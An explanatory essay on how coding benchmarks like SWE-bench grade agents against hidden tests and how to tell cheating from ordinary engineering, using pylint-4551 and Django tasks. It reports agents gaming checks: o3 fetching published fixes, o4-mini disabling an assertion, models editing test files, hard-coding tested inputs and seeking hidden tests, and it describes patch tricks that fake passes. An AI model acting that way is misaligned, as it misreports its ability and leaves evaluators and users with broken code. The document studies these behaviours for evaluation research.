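# Telling benchmark cheating from legitimate engineering in coding tasks

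## How coding benchmarks grade a solution against hidden tests

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Most of these systems are now agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Grading is usually automatic. A program runs the agent's code against tests hidden from the agent, and the agent gets credit for the task if the tests pass. This takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it, but it relies on the tests matching the task description. Tests often also check details that the description leaves out, such as specific names and wordings. An agent that passes such a test may have read the codebase well, guessed, or seen the answer before. Much of the argument about whether agents cheat on coding benchmarks concerns these passes.

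### How a repaired bug becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for a family of benchmarks. It draws its tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users there file issues to report bugs or request features, and contributors answer with pull requests, which propose changes to the code and often include new tests. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. It then ran each one's tests on the code before and after the fix and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

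One of them, pylint-4551, shows the whole procedure and most of its difficulties. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes. It ships with pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a codebase's classes in a standard notation called UML. A user opened an issue titled *Use Python type hints for UML generation*, complaining that pyreverse ignored type hints, the optional notes that declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user's example was a class with the argument `a: str = None`, a text string that defaults to nothing, and the user hoped the diagram would show something like `a : String`. The issue stayed open for years. In 2021 a contributor wrote a fix, with tests, and the maintainers merged it.

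To make a task, the benchmark's scripts split the pull request into two patches. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the test patch, and all other changes become the reference fix, or gold patch. The scripts then reset the repository to the commit just before the fix. The issue's title and body become the specification, the only description of the task the agent gets.

| Part of the task | In pylint-4551 | Does the agent see it? |
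|---|---|---|
| Specification | Title and body of the issue | Yes |
| Repository | Pylint's code just before the fix | Yes |
| Reference fix | The pull request's changes to ordinary code | No |
| Test patch | The pull request's changes to test files | No |
| Test lists | Names of the tests that decide the score | No |

Anyone can download the public dataset, which includes four of these parts in full. It identifies the repository by project and exact commit. SWE-bench's guide to the data marks the reference fix with a note not to look at it when trying to solve the problem.

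The agent is not given the discussion below the issue. In this case it misses a small amount of information, since one commenter had objected that the type hint in the user's example was itself incorrect, and another had agreed.

The average SWE-bench task has a 195-word issue and a 438,000-line codebase, and the reference fix changes about 33 lines. SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with the same basic design, also gives the agent lists of requirements and interfaces in the task description.

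### From patch to score

The agent works on the old copy of the repository and submits a patch, a file that records which lines to add and remove. The harness, the program that grades the patch, then starts from a clean copy. It installs the project, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the tests.

Two lists of hidden tests decide whether a solution passes. The evaluation tests, which SWE-bench labels FAIL_TO_PASS, fail before the reference fix and pass after it, so they are supposed to show that the agent solved the problem. The regression tests, labeled PASS_TO_PASS, pass both before and after the fix, and they check that the agent broke nothing that used to work. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 regression tests per task. Six tasks in ten have exactly one evaluation test, so a single assertion can decide whether the agent gets credit.

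A SWE-bench task counts as resolved only if every evaluation test and every regression test passes, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. The grading code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* labels a solution a partial success if it passes some but not all evaluation tests and every regression test, but the headline score is the percentage of tasks fully resolved. The best model in the original 2023 paper resolved 1.96% of tasks. By February 2026, the leading score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers.

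### Why the tests confirm one fix

Taking the tests from the pull request was sensible. Somebody who knew the project had already written them and the maintainers had accepted them, so the benchmark could grow to thousands of tasks with very little human labour. Running the tests before and after the fix also shows that they distinguish the broken code from the repaired code.

A contributor who writes tests for a pull request only needs to check the solution in that pull request and has no reason to allow for others. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) write in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that most of the tests exist to confirm that one fix works, "not to accept every fix that works". The benchmark's own validation runs the tests on just two versions of the code, the unfixed one and the reference fix, so it doesn't show whether the tests would accept a different fix. Jimenez and colleagues list creative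 freedom among the benchmark's strengths, because a model may solve an issue differently from the original pull request, but whether the tests allow that freedom varies from task to task.

A hidden test can require details that the issue description leaves out. In scikit-learn-14520, a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` option and asks whether they have missed something. The test requires a deprecation warning, a notice that the option will be removed in a future version, and the warning must match the expected text exactly, including the version numbers. The contributors settled the wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of a task that an agent could hardly solve from the description.

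In pylint-4551, a correct solution can fail earlier, before any test runs. The test file begins by importing `get_annotation`, `get_visibility` and `infer_node` from pyreverse's utilities file, `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`. Only `get_visibility` existed before the fix. The contributor created the other two to hold the new logic, and the issue mentions neither. If either is missing, Python raises an ImportError and the testing framework cannot load the file. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the error and points out that a correct solution does not need a function with the missing name. For instance, an agent could draw exactly the diagram the user wanted by reading the type hints inside the module that collects the class attributes, and it would still fail.

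The solution would even fail tests of code it never touched. Pylint's test file, as it stood shortly after the fix, also checks `get_visibility`, an old function that sorts names into public and private ones. Those checks would fail along with the rest of the file. The benchmark's procedure would count them as evaluation tests too, because the new import line makes them fail on the unfixed code and they pass once the reference fix is in place.

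A solution that gets the names right can still fail. The tests pass `get_annotation` a piece of parsed Python code and expect an object with a `name` attribute. For the user's own example, `a: str = None`, `name` must be `Optional[str]`, Python's way of writing "a string or nothing". This is arguably the better answer, and it fits the objection in the issue's discussion. But the specification calls for `String`, so an agent that followed it literally would fail on this point too.

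The benchmark's designers, Jimenez and colleagues, meant to exclude every task whose tests call functions that the reference fix introduces, reasoning that such names are usually arbitrary and that even a human developer might find the task impossible. Their scripts were supposed to discard any task whose log showed an ImportError before the fix, but pylint-4551 somehow got through. It also passed a second screen, in which OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Three reviewers examined each task, and a severe rating from any one of them was enough to remove it, so none of the three can have rated this task's tests as a severe problem. That is not very surprising, because the reviewers were not necessarily experts in the codebases, and `get_annotation` is such an ordinary name that a reader could easily assume it already existed.

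### Two ways for the grade to be wrong

Hidden tests can inflate the score by accepting a wrong patch (a false pass) or deflate it by rejecting a correct one (a false failure).

False passes, where the tests accept a wrong patch, are easier to demonstrate than false failures, where they reject a correct one. Aggarwal and Hu observe that a single wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test. A failing patch proves nothing by itself because it may be wrong, and someone has to compare it with an informally worded issue to find out. Research on false passes has therefore relied on automation. SWE-ABS, a project Aggarwal and Hu cite, generated stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. False failures have mostly been found through slow expert review, including the audits of SWE-bench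 Verified and SWE-bench Pro that OpenAI published in 2026. Correcting one kind of error can also cause the other, since a test loose enough to accept every correct fix may also accept some wrong ones.

A false pass can be an honest mistake that the tests fail to catch, or it can come from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. The narrower term for exploiting a gap in the automatic grading is grader gaming. Comments in SWE-bench's grading code describe two such gaps and how the developers closed them. A patch could cause all the evaluation tests to be skipped, and without a special rule the harness would have found no failures and marked the task resolved. A patch could also print its own lines saying that tests had passed, so the harness now compares the log with the exit status of the test command. Anyone who reads the patch can see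 tricks like these. A function called `get_annotation` is not suspicious in that way, because it is ordinary working code and the reference fix contains one too.

### Four routes to the same name

An agent that writes `get_annotation` in the right file and passes could have chosen the name by following the pattern of the surrounding code. Before the fix, Pylint's utilities file already contained `get_visibility`, which takes a name and returns its visibility, along with `get_default_options` and a method called `get_callbacks`. A developer adding a function that returns an annotation could easily arrive at `get_annotation`. The other new function's name is harder to guess this way because nothing in the file begins with `infer_`, although the function wraps an existing method called `infer`.

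The agent may also have guessed the function's name. "Annotation" is Python's own word for a type hint attached to a variable, and "get" is probably among the most common first words of function names across programming languages. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might intuit the need for such a function. It is hard to tell a good guess from a pattern followed half-consciously, even for a person describing their own work.

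A model may also have memorized the fix, which has been public since 2021, because developers train models on open-source code. OpenAI had direct evidence of memorization on a different task, django-14725. The tests for that task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a guess that the parameter was added to the Django web framework "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it was added in 4.1.

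The agent may also have looked the name up during the run. Pylint still had tests for both functions in version 4.0.5, so an agent with internet access could find them in a current copy of the project. The public dataset also contains the reference fix. If the local copy of the repository includes its later history, the agent doesn't need a connection. Aggarwal and Hu list guessing, inference from the repository and recall from training as the ways to pass tests that demand unstated details. An agent with search tools can also look those details up.

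The score takes none of this into account. The harness function that writes the result receives the task's tests, the agent's patch and model name, and the log of the test run. It does not get the transcript, which records what the agent read, ran and reasoned. Four agents that reach the same patch by the four routes will all have *F* = 1 and *R* = 1, and each will get credit for one resolved task on the leaderboard. An agent that draws the correct diagram with a function called `annotation_of` gets no credit, just like an agent that submits an empty patch.

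## What counts as cheating: rules, intent and validity

Most people would probably call it cheating to copy `get_annotation` from a later release of Pylint, and ordinary engineering to work the name out from the surrounding code. Published definitions of cheating do not all agree, and they are even harder to apply when an agent simply remembers the fix. Two government institutes that test AI models have each written a definition. Philosophers were debating what counts as cheating long before that, mostly in sport and exams.

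### Three definitions

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research blog post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task "is intended to measure and its implementation" and solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the evaluators want to measure.

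The definition is deliberately based only on the evaluator's intent. NIST's *Background* page to the post (2025) explains that a model can cheat without breaking any rule in its prompt, and that CAISI does not try to determine whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was violating the task's unstated expectations.

CAISI sorts cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent uses information that the evaluators didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation, such as the published fix on GitHub. In grader gaming, a solution scores well without doing the intended task. CAISI distinguishes both from training contamination, where a benchmark's tasks or fixes are in the model's training data. Solution contamination can occur without training contamination, since an agent can look up a solution published after its training ended.

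*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as doing something "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" to reach a goal by a shortcut or other unintended route that the task should not permit. The agent must be pursuing a goal, but AISI uses the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". AISI caught every model it tested attempting to cheat.

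Philosophers have usually required more than a broken rule for an act to count as cheating. Green (2004), in the *Law and Philosophy* article *Cheating*, sets two requirements. First, the person must break a rule that is mandatory and prescribes behavior rather than merely describing it. The rule must also regulate an activity rather than help define one, as the rule for moving a bishop helps define chess, and it must govern the conduct of participants rather than the decisions of officials. Second, the rule must be fair and evenly enforced, and the person must break it intending to gain an advantage over somebody with whom they share a cooperative, rule-governed relationship.

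For short, these are a validity definition, a rule definition and an intent definition, although the last one needs a broken rule too.

### Four agents on one task

Suppose that four agents attempt pylint-4551, the task of making Pylint's diagrams show type hints. The issue is their only instruction. They have internet access, and nobody has told them what they may use it for. All of them pass. (Each would also need the second new name, `infer_node`, which can be left aside here.)

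One agent sees `get_visibility` in the utilities file and names its own function to match. Another writes `get_annotation` because it remembers the fix from training. A third installs the current release of Pylint and copies the function. A fourth writes a `get_annotation` that recognizes the few inputs the tests use, such as `a: str = None`, and returns the expected text for each. It might have memorized those inputs. Its function can't read type hints in general, so it would be useless on any other class. This is special-casing, which means writing code that handles the tested inputs without solving the general problem.

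| How the agent passed | Validity definition | Rule definition | Intent definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a pattern in the code | Not cheating | Not cheating | Not cheating |
| Wrote it from memory of the fix | Unclear: the score loses validity, but neither category fits | Not cheating | Not cheating |
| Copied it from a later release | Cheating (solution contamination) | Cheating, if the unstated scope excludes lookup | Not cheating, unless a rule forbade it |
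| Hard-coded the tested values | Cheating (grader gaming) | Cheating | Cheating only if "fix this issue" is a rule and the agent broke it to gain an advantage |

The definitions agree only on the agent that followed the pattern. It used a file that the contributor also had open in 2021, and it broke no rule.

Remembering a fix from training is the hardest case for the validity definition. CAISI objects to solution contamination because a developer repairing real software cannot look ahead at somebody else's repair of the same problem. A developer in 2021 could not have remembered the repair either, so the score is misleading in the same way. OpenAI compares training on benchmark tasks to giving students the problems and solutions before a test. Still, the agent fetched nothing during the run, and its patch does what the user asked, so the pass is neither solution contamination nor grader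 gaming. Whether it meets the general definition depends on how broadly "exploits" is read. A student who answers an exam question they once saw on a practice sheet has an advantage, but "exploited a gap" is an odd description of what they did. The case is easy under the other two definitions, because recalling something is hardly an out-of-scope action and no rule forbade it.

CAISI found OpenAI's model o3 behaving like the copying agent on SWE-bench Verified. It either fetched the latest version of a library from GitHub or installed it with a package manager and read the source. AISI counts searching the internet for solutions among the common forms of cheating, but its examples come from hacking tasks with a written scope and written rules. A GitHub issue has neither, so anyone applying the rule definition has to infer the scope. Green's account doesn't apply until a rule exists, however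 much the agent wanted the credit.

Hard-coding is difficult to classify under the intent definition. "Fix this issue" is an instruction, but it is less clear that ignoring it breaks a rule, since a plumber who does a bad job hasn't necessarily cheated. Green also requires an advantage over some party, which could be the rival models on the leaderboard, which the agent may know nothing about, or the user who receives code that doesn't work. The institutes don't have this difficulty. CAISI looks for patches that pass the tests but would clearly fail as a repair in the real codebase, and AISI lists hard-coded answers among the behaviour that others had already documented.

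### When the benchmark is at fault

Under the validity definition, an agent can cheat through the effect of its solution alone, so somebody else's decision can turn an innocent agent into a cheat. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) says that its staff learned of the difference from other people's transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation stated no clear preference. An agent that read a newer release of the software it was fixing in CAISI's set-up was using internet access it had been given, and no instruction ruled this out. Programmers often do the same to check whether an update has already fixed their bug.

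Defenders of the definition can reply that it does not judge a model's character, since NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue. The word "exploits" also narrows the definition somewhat, because an agent that merely passes a poor test has not exploited it. Defenders can also argue that counting lookups as successes is unfair in practice, because a model that keeps to the intended task then scores worse than one that doesn't.

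Some exam rules work similarly. The University of Twente defines cheating as any action or negligence by a student that prevents an accurate assessment of what the student knows and can do. Negligence requires no intent, so a student can break this rule through carelessness. But students can read the rule before the exam, and it applies only to what the student did or neglected to do. If an examiner leaves the answers on the back of the question paper, that also prevents an accurate assessment, but the student hasn't been negligent.

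In *A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports*, MacRae (2023) makes the same distinction between players and officials. An umpire can be incompetent or corrupt but cannot cheat, because cheating is a wrong that competitors commit. A benchmark's designers are much like the umpire. If their tests reward the wrong thing, that is a good reason to discount the score but a weak reason to accuse the agent of cheating.

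The definition also depends on someone having decided what the task is supposed to measure. If pylint-4551 measures the skill of drawing type hints in diagrams, a test that requires the name `get_annotation` interferes with the measurement. Requiring a name in the local style is at least partly relevant if the task measures the skill of fitting new code into an old codebase. The issue doesn't resolve which skill is being measured, because its author was reporting a bug and had no benchmark in mind.

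### Rules that nobody stated

Defining cheating as breaking the rules works well for AISI, whose hacking tasks each come with a defined scope. The definition is harder to apply when the specification is a GitHub issue, which gives less detail about what is allowed, and even explicit rules can be wrong. CAISI found that its own prompts had left out one rule and made another too broad. On Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, it had not told models that they couldn't look up the answers online, so the definition would excuse an agent that copied one. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack a known software vulnerability, it had forbidden them to look up "any additional information" about the vulnerability. An agent would therefore be cheating if it downloaded the program's source code, as human researchers often do, even though CAISI thought this was reasonable.

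The usual reply is that some rules apply without being written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) describes three positions that philosophers take on this issue in sport. Formalists recognize only the written rules. Conventionalists add the unwritten customs by which players apply them. Broad internalists also appeal to the principles that give the sport its purpose.

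Their best-known example comes from an 1887 baseball game. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just crossed home plate when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher, and a teammate scored. The rules barred only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack, having scored, was no longer a base runner. The umpire called the teammate out anyway, because if players who had already scored could hold back the catcher, they would soon have been wrestling him at home plate. The decision stood, and the rule-makers later prohibited this kind of interference.

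The argument also applies fairly well to solution lookup. A test of whether an agent can repair software makes little sense if the agent may download the repair, so an evaluator can reasonably treat downloading it as forbidden without having said so. AISI's definition allows this, because it covers shortcuts that a task "should not" permit as well as those it was not meant to permit.

But some unwritten expectations deserve less respect than others. MacRae gives an example from professional basketball, where it is customary at the end of a decided game for the leading team to hold the ball and the losing team to let the clock run out. A player who ignores this custom and scores will annoy the other players. MacRae argues that this isn't cheating, because the player has broken no rule and has, if anything, kept competing. By that standard, an agent that ignores an evaluator's unstated wishes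 cheats only if it defeats the purpose of the test.

People still have to agree on where that point lies, which is hard even with a written rubric. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs from scratch, uses nine judges and flags a run when at least five find a violation. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rebuilding a program called handlr and read the source code of other people's libraries that happened to be stored on the machine, but not the source of handlr itself. The rubric listed reading such code as a violation, and five judges flagged it, just enough for the run to count as cheating. The other four considered it legitimate because the libraries were not the program the model had to rebuild. A Pylint agent could prompt similar disagreement by installing the current release to see how its diagrams look, without opening the utilities file.

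### Intent without a record

Defining cheating by intent is difficult even when the definition is applied only to humans. On the common-sense definition, a cheat intentionally breaks the rules to gain a competitive advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this definition as full of difficulties. It leaves out violations of unwritten norms, and it fits badly when a player breaks a rule to make up for an earlier refereeing error that favoured the opponent.

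In *Did Armstrong Cheat?*, Moore (2017) applies an account much like Green's to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who used performance-enhancing drugs, and argues that Armstrong met none of its conditions for cheating. The riders' working rules differed from the official ones, the dopers were not seeking an unfair advantage on one plausible reading of fairness, and officials hardly enforced the ban. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the account. Under it, almost no one would count as cheating on a leaderboard where lookups are common and nobody checks.

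MacRae avoids that result by dropping the requirement of an unfair advantage. If two teams deliberately injure each other's best player, they remain on equal terms, but the game no longer shows the excellence it is meant to show. Similarly, if two models both copy their fixes, their ranking may be correct, but their scores are weak evidence of their ability to repair software.

Establishing intent also requires evidence, which is often missing with AI agents. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about their cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce as they work. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes from one action to the next, rarely wrote any for the action that cheated. Asking models afterwards helped little because they frequently described what they had done as allowed. AISI accepts that some of this may be genuine misunderstanding.

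One approach is to infer an agent's intent from its actions, as courts do with people. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of hacking tasks, judges the intent of a web search by its query. It flags any query that names the challenge or the competition, even if the agent never downloads a solution. Likewise, when an agent is fixing a Pylint issue, a search for the issue's exact title and the word "fix" is stronger evidence that it is looking for an existing solution than a search for how Python stores type hints.

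Another approach is to ask what a reasonable person would have done. Maryland's school testing regulations, quoted in Education Week (2000), hold conduct in test administration to a "reasonable-person standard", so an investigator doesn't need to know what a teacher was thinking. This standard is hard to apply to agents because nobody has yet established what a reasonable agent does when given open internet access and a vague bug report.

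Researchers can also define cheating by what the code does, without judging intent. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave agents tasks in which one test contradicted the others, and counted a run as cheating if the agent changed the test file or if its solution passed the contradictory test, usually by a special case for that one input. The study states that this identifies rule-breaking, not intent. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic have built impossible versions of coding benchmarks, on which any pass implies a shortcut. Both methods need a test that no honest solution could pass, but an honest solution could pass the test for `get_annotation`.

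All of these replies work better for copying and hard-coding, which leave evidence such as a query, a download or a strange function, than for memory, which may leave none. This matters less for an intent definition, because an agent that remembers the name has broken no rule. But applying the validity definition requires knowing whether the agent remembered the name or followed a pattern, even though the definition was designed to avoid questions about what goes on inside the model.

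### Three questions in one word

MacRae points out that "wrong" has two senses. A teacher who marks an answer on a logic test wrong is reporting an error, not a moral failing. In MacRae's central cases, cheating is wrong in both senses, because the cheat acts badly and the contest fails to serve its purpose. With coding agents, one often happens without the other. Agents also produce code that other people might use, so a disputed pass raises three questions: whether the score is valid, whether the agent behaved badly, and whether the code is any good.

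The score, the code and the behaviour in a single run can deserve different judgements. CAISI describes a run in which o3 wrote that it would download the change from GitHub for "a lesson", then fetched the latest version of the function it was supposed to fix. Suppose no rule prohibited looking up the fix, and o3 submitted that function unchanged. The score would be no evidence that o3 can repair the bug, but the code would probably be very good, since the project's maintainers had accepted it. An employer who wanted the bug fixed might well be pleased with the behaviour.

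Other runs give other combinations. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug in which an assertion, a built-in check, failed because some keys and values overlapped. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but the model disabled the check and passed. The score is invalid and the code is bad, but the behaviour could be anything from a deliberate trick to a poor understanding of what counts as a repair. CAISI also found several models editing the test files on SWE-bench Verified. These attempts look worse than o3's download, but they didn't affect the scores because the harness restores the files before grading. An agent that draws the diagram correctly with a function called `annotation_of` has done nothing wrong and has written good code, but its score is invalid because it is too low.

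Writers on the ethics of exams have long disagreed about whether an attempt to cheat matters if it fails. *Why Cheating is Wrong* (2011) defines cheating as fraud or deceit and holds that it is wrong whatever its effect on assessment. It replies to Bouville, who, by its account, considered cheating wrong only to the extent that it has material consequences for learning and assessment. Someone who only wants an accurate leaderboard can side with Bouville and ignore a model's edits to test files if they didn't affect its score, but someone deciding whether to give the model access to a company's servers has good reason to take those edits into account.

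Treating the questions as one can badly distort a measurement. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes tried to access hidden tests and hidden source code. METR's standard method marks every cheating attempt as a failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Marking them as failures treats bad behaviour as inability, though the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, while marking them as successes gives it credit for tasks it may have been unable to solve that way. To find out which tasks the model can solve, METR would have to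 rerun them with the exploits closed.

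## Undocumented conventions and backward compatibility as ordinary engineering

An agent that calls its function `get_annotation` because the same file already contains `get_visibility` has not cheated under any of the three definitions. Programmers routinely follow unstated conventions like this, and their colleagues expect them to. But a large codebase contains a precedent for almost anything, so "it followed the existing code" should not always count as a defence.

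### Habits that nobody wrote down

Code is easier to use when similar functions behave alike. In dask, a Python library for large computations, the array functions `linspace` and `arange` choose a default number type when the caller passes `dtype=None`. A related function, `eye`, used to crash on the same value, and the behaviour of the other two makes it fairly obvious that it should have chosen a default too. Exception types, which tell a calling program what kind of error has occurred, follow similar patterns. In the numerical library NumPy, `put` raises a `ValueError` when somebody tries to write to a read-only array, so a developer adding the missing check to the related function `putmask` would naturally raise a `ValueError` too. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accepted both cases for its benchmark, in which agents search a repository for bugs without a bug report.

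The same goes for return values and messages. If every lookup function in a project returns `None` for a missing record, a new one that raises an exception will surprise whoever calls it. A monitoring script may search the logs for "connection refused" and stop working when somebody improves the wording of that error message.

Reviewers often reject working code that ignores these habits. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from records of developers working with AI agents. It scores patches on clarity, design and "repository fit", which is how well a patch matches the neighbouring files and the project's tools and configuration style. The agents never saw the criteria. Among patches that passed the tests, the quality check rejected 2.1% on public repositories and 12.6% on a company's private codebase of about 473,000 lines.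 These rates are only loosely comparable because just one of the four models worked on the private code. They also don't separate poor fit from poor clarity or design. A language model wrote the criteria and gave the scores, but four of the company's engineers reviewed the criteria for tasks based on their own team's code and endorsed 99.6% of those on repository fit.

Existing callers give a developer a stronger reason to conform than style does. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, spent years changing the company's core C++ libraries and found that even the simplest change could cause failures in some distant system. Wright concluded that once enough people use an interface that one program offers to others, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of what the developer promised in the documentation. Google quotes this conclusion, which programmers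 call Hyrum's law, in its book on software engineering.

Google's example is the order in which a program lists the members of a set. Most programmers know that they shouldn't rely on this order, but some programs do, often by accident. A service might send the values to another program in whatever order they come out, and that program's author might start to rely on the order. Some languages now shuffle the order on purpose to prevent this. Google reports that some code uses the shuffling as a crude random-number generator, so removing it would break that code too.

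Hyrum's law describes what users do, and it doesn't oblige maintainers to preserve everything. If it did, they could never fix a bug, because somebody might rely on it. Google weighs the risk of breaking users against the value of a change, and adds that clear promises give maintainers some freedom. For the same reason, a hidden test isn't fair merely because some user might depend on the behaviour it checks. The repository should contain some sign that users depend on that behaviour.

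### An old parameter with existing callers

Suppose that a library has a function for reading text files into tables, and that its parameter `sep` sets the character between columns:

```python
def load_table(path, sep=","):
    with open(path) as f:
        return [line.rstrip("\n").split(sep) for line in f]
```

The matching function for writing files calls this parameter `delimiter`, and an issue asks for `load_table` to use the same name. Simply renaming it would break every program that contains a call like `load_table("supplier.txt", sep="|")`. A careful developer therefore keeps the old name as a deprecated alias, which still works but warns the caller to switch:

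```python
import warnings

def load_table(path, delimiter=",", *, sep=None):
    if sep is not None:
        warnings.warn("sep is deprecated, use delimiter",
                      DeprecationWarning, stacklevel=2)
        delimiter = sep
    with open(path) as f:
        return [line.rstrip("\n").split(delimiter) for line in f]
```

The issue contains no mention of an alias, so the justification has to come from the repository. A search for `load_table` might find the old name in a script under `examples/`. The developer could update that script, so this call alone doesn't require an alias. But users outside the repository also learned to write `sep` from the script, and the developer can't update their programs. The case for an alias is stronger if the function has appeared in a published release, or if the changelog shows that the project kept old names working after earlier renames. It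 is much weaker if the function's name starts with an underscore, Python's usual mark for private code, and every caller is in the repository. The developer can then change all the callers at once, which makes an alias unnecessary.

Addy Osmani, a software engineer whom Willison (2026) quotes, advises programmers to design deprecations "as migrations with time, tooling, and empathy". The warning in the example helps users migrate, because `stacklevel=2` makes it point to the line in their program that needs to change.

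The new version still breaks callers that pass `sep=None`. The old function passed `None` to Python's `split`, which divided the line at any run of spaces or tabs. Nobody had promised this behavior, but a user with untidy files could easily have discovered it. The new function treats `None` as if the caller had left out `sep`, so it splits the line at commas without a warning. Using a special marker object as the default instead of `None` would fix this. A hidden test for `sep=None` would be reasonable if the repository contained such a call, but much harder to defend otherwise.

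### Specified, established or open

A test for `load_table` could check that `delimiter` works, which the issue specifies, or that `sep="|"` still works, which existing callers rely on. It could also check the wording of the warning, which is left open unless the project's earlier deprecation warnings follow a fixed form. The exact warning text that scikit-learn-14520 requires includes details that were left open in this way.

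Aggarwal and Hu use the same three classes in their Spec-Test Coverage Gap, a measure of how far a task's tests go beyond what the agent is told. They instruct language-model judges to list everything the tests require and mark each requirement as settled by the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For a settled requirement, the judge has to quote the specification or name the convention. For an open one, it has to describe a reasonable correct fix that would fail the tests, or explain why there is none.

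The judge then imagines several competent developers who know the repository and each fix the problem correctly, working from the specification without access to the tests or the reference fix. It scores from 1 to 4 whether all of their solutions would pass. A fix counts only if a developer could plausibly write it from the specification and it handles both the reported case and closely related inputs. This excludes contrived solutions and patches that repair only the example in the issue. Aggarwal and Hu's instructions include invented examples for the scores.

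| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, directly specified | The tests check what the specification describes, almost word for word | The issue says that `q.clear()` leaves items in a queue, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2, reasonably specified | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard exception type or an existing pattern | The issue says that 2.5 should round to 3.0, and the test also checks that -2.5 rounds to -3.0 |
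| 3, mildly overspecified | The tests check visible behaviour but accept only one of several valid choices | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test requires one exact message |
| 4, significantly overspecified | The tests check how the developer wrote the fix, for example through a private function or a new name that the specification never mentions | The issue says that saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects a question mark in place of the emoji |

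Scores of 1 and 2 mean that every reasonable correct fix passes, and scores of 3 and 4 mean that some fail. One bad assertion is enough for a high score. The judge must give at least a 3 whenever a reasonable alternative would fail, even if most developers would probably have made the choice that the tests require.

Under this last rule, whether a test is fair is a separate question from whether an agent passed it honestly. A convention makes a test fair only if it leaves one reasonable choice, but even a weak convention can explain how an honest agent matched the test. In pylint-4551, the existing names make `get_annotation` a likely choice, but `annotation_of` would work just as well and the issue mentions neither, so the test deserves a 4. An agent that chose `get_annotation` by following the file's pattern still passed honestly.

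### Two Django tasks

Aggarwal and Hu give two tasks from the web framework Django as examples of overspecified tests. In one of them, django-16667, a form widget with separate fields for year, month and day crashes when a request supplies a very large number. The specification requires a fix for the crash but doesn't define what the widget should return instead. For other invalid dates, such as 30 February, the widget already returns the submitted values. A developer who follows this precedent will return the large numbers too, and will fail because the test requires the string `"0-0-0"`.

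The required string is therefore undetermined at best, and the nearest convention suggests a different one. The maintainers may have had a good reason to discard the numbers, but none appears in the issue. The task scores a 4 if `"0-0-0"` is a sentinel, an artificial value meaning "no usable date", and a 3 if it is one of several valid visible results. Either way, an agent's producing exactly this string needs more explanation than its writing `get_annotation`.

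The other task, django-13794, concerns lazy strings, such as translations, whose text Django works out only when a program needs it. Django's `add` filter, which joins two values in a page template, returned an empty string when one value was ordinary text and the other was a lazy string. The specification requires the filter to join them, and the filter's existing behaviour implies that results for ordinary values must not change. But one of the tests bypasses the filter and uses `+` to add two lazy integers.

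A developer could convert the lazy string to ordinary text inside the filter, which would solve the reported problem but fail this test. Another might decide that the fault is in the lazy objects and add support for `+` to them, which could pass it. Many engineers would prefer to fix the underlying cause, but that doesn't make the smaller repair wrong. Support for `+` between lazy integers is an open requirement, and tests that exercise different code from what the issue describes get a 4 on the scale.

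Passing the lazy-integer test is much less suspicious than matching `"0-0-0"`, even though both details are left open. An agent can pass it without thinking about integers, by choosing a general solution, but a general solution to the date problem won't produce `"0-0-0"` unless somebody chooses that string.

### Hidden tests and hidden requirements

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a specification asks for correct handling of all valid JSON, a common data format, the tests may use any valid JSON file, including one the agent has never seen. If it asks for JSON and CSV, the tests should not also require YAML, another format. If it asks for an error log, the tests should not demand an exact wording that the specification doesn't give.

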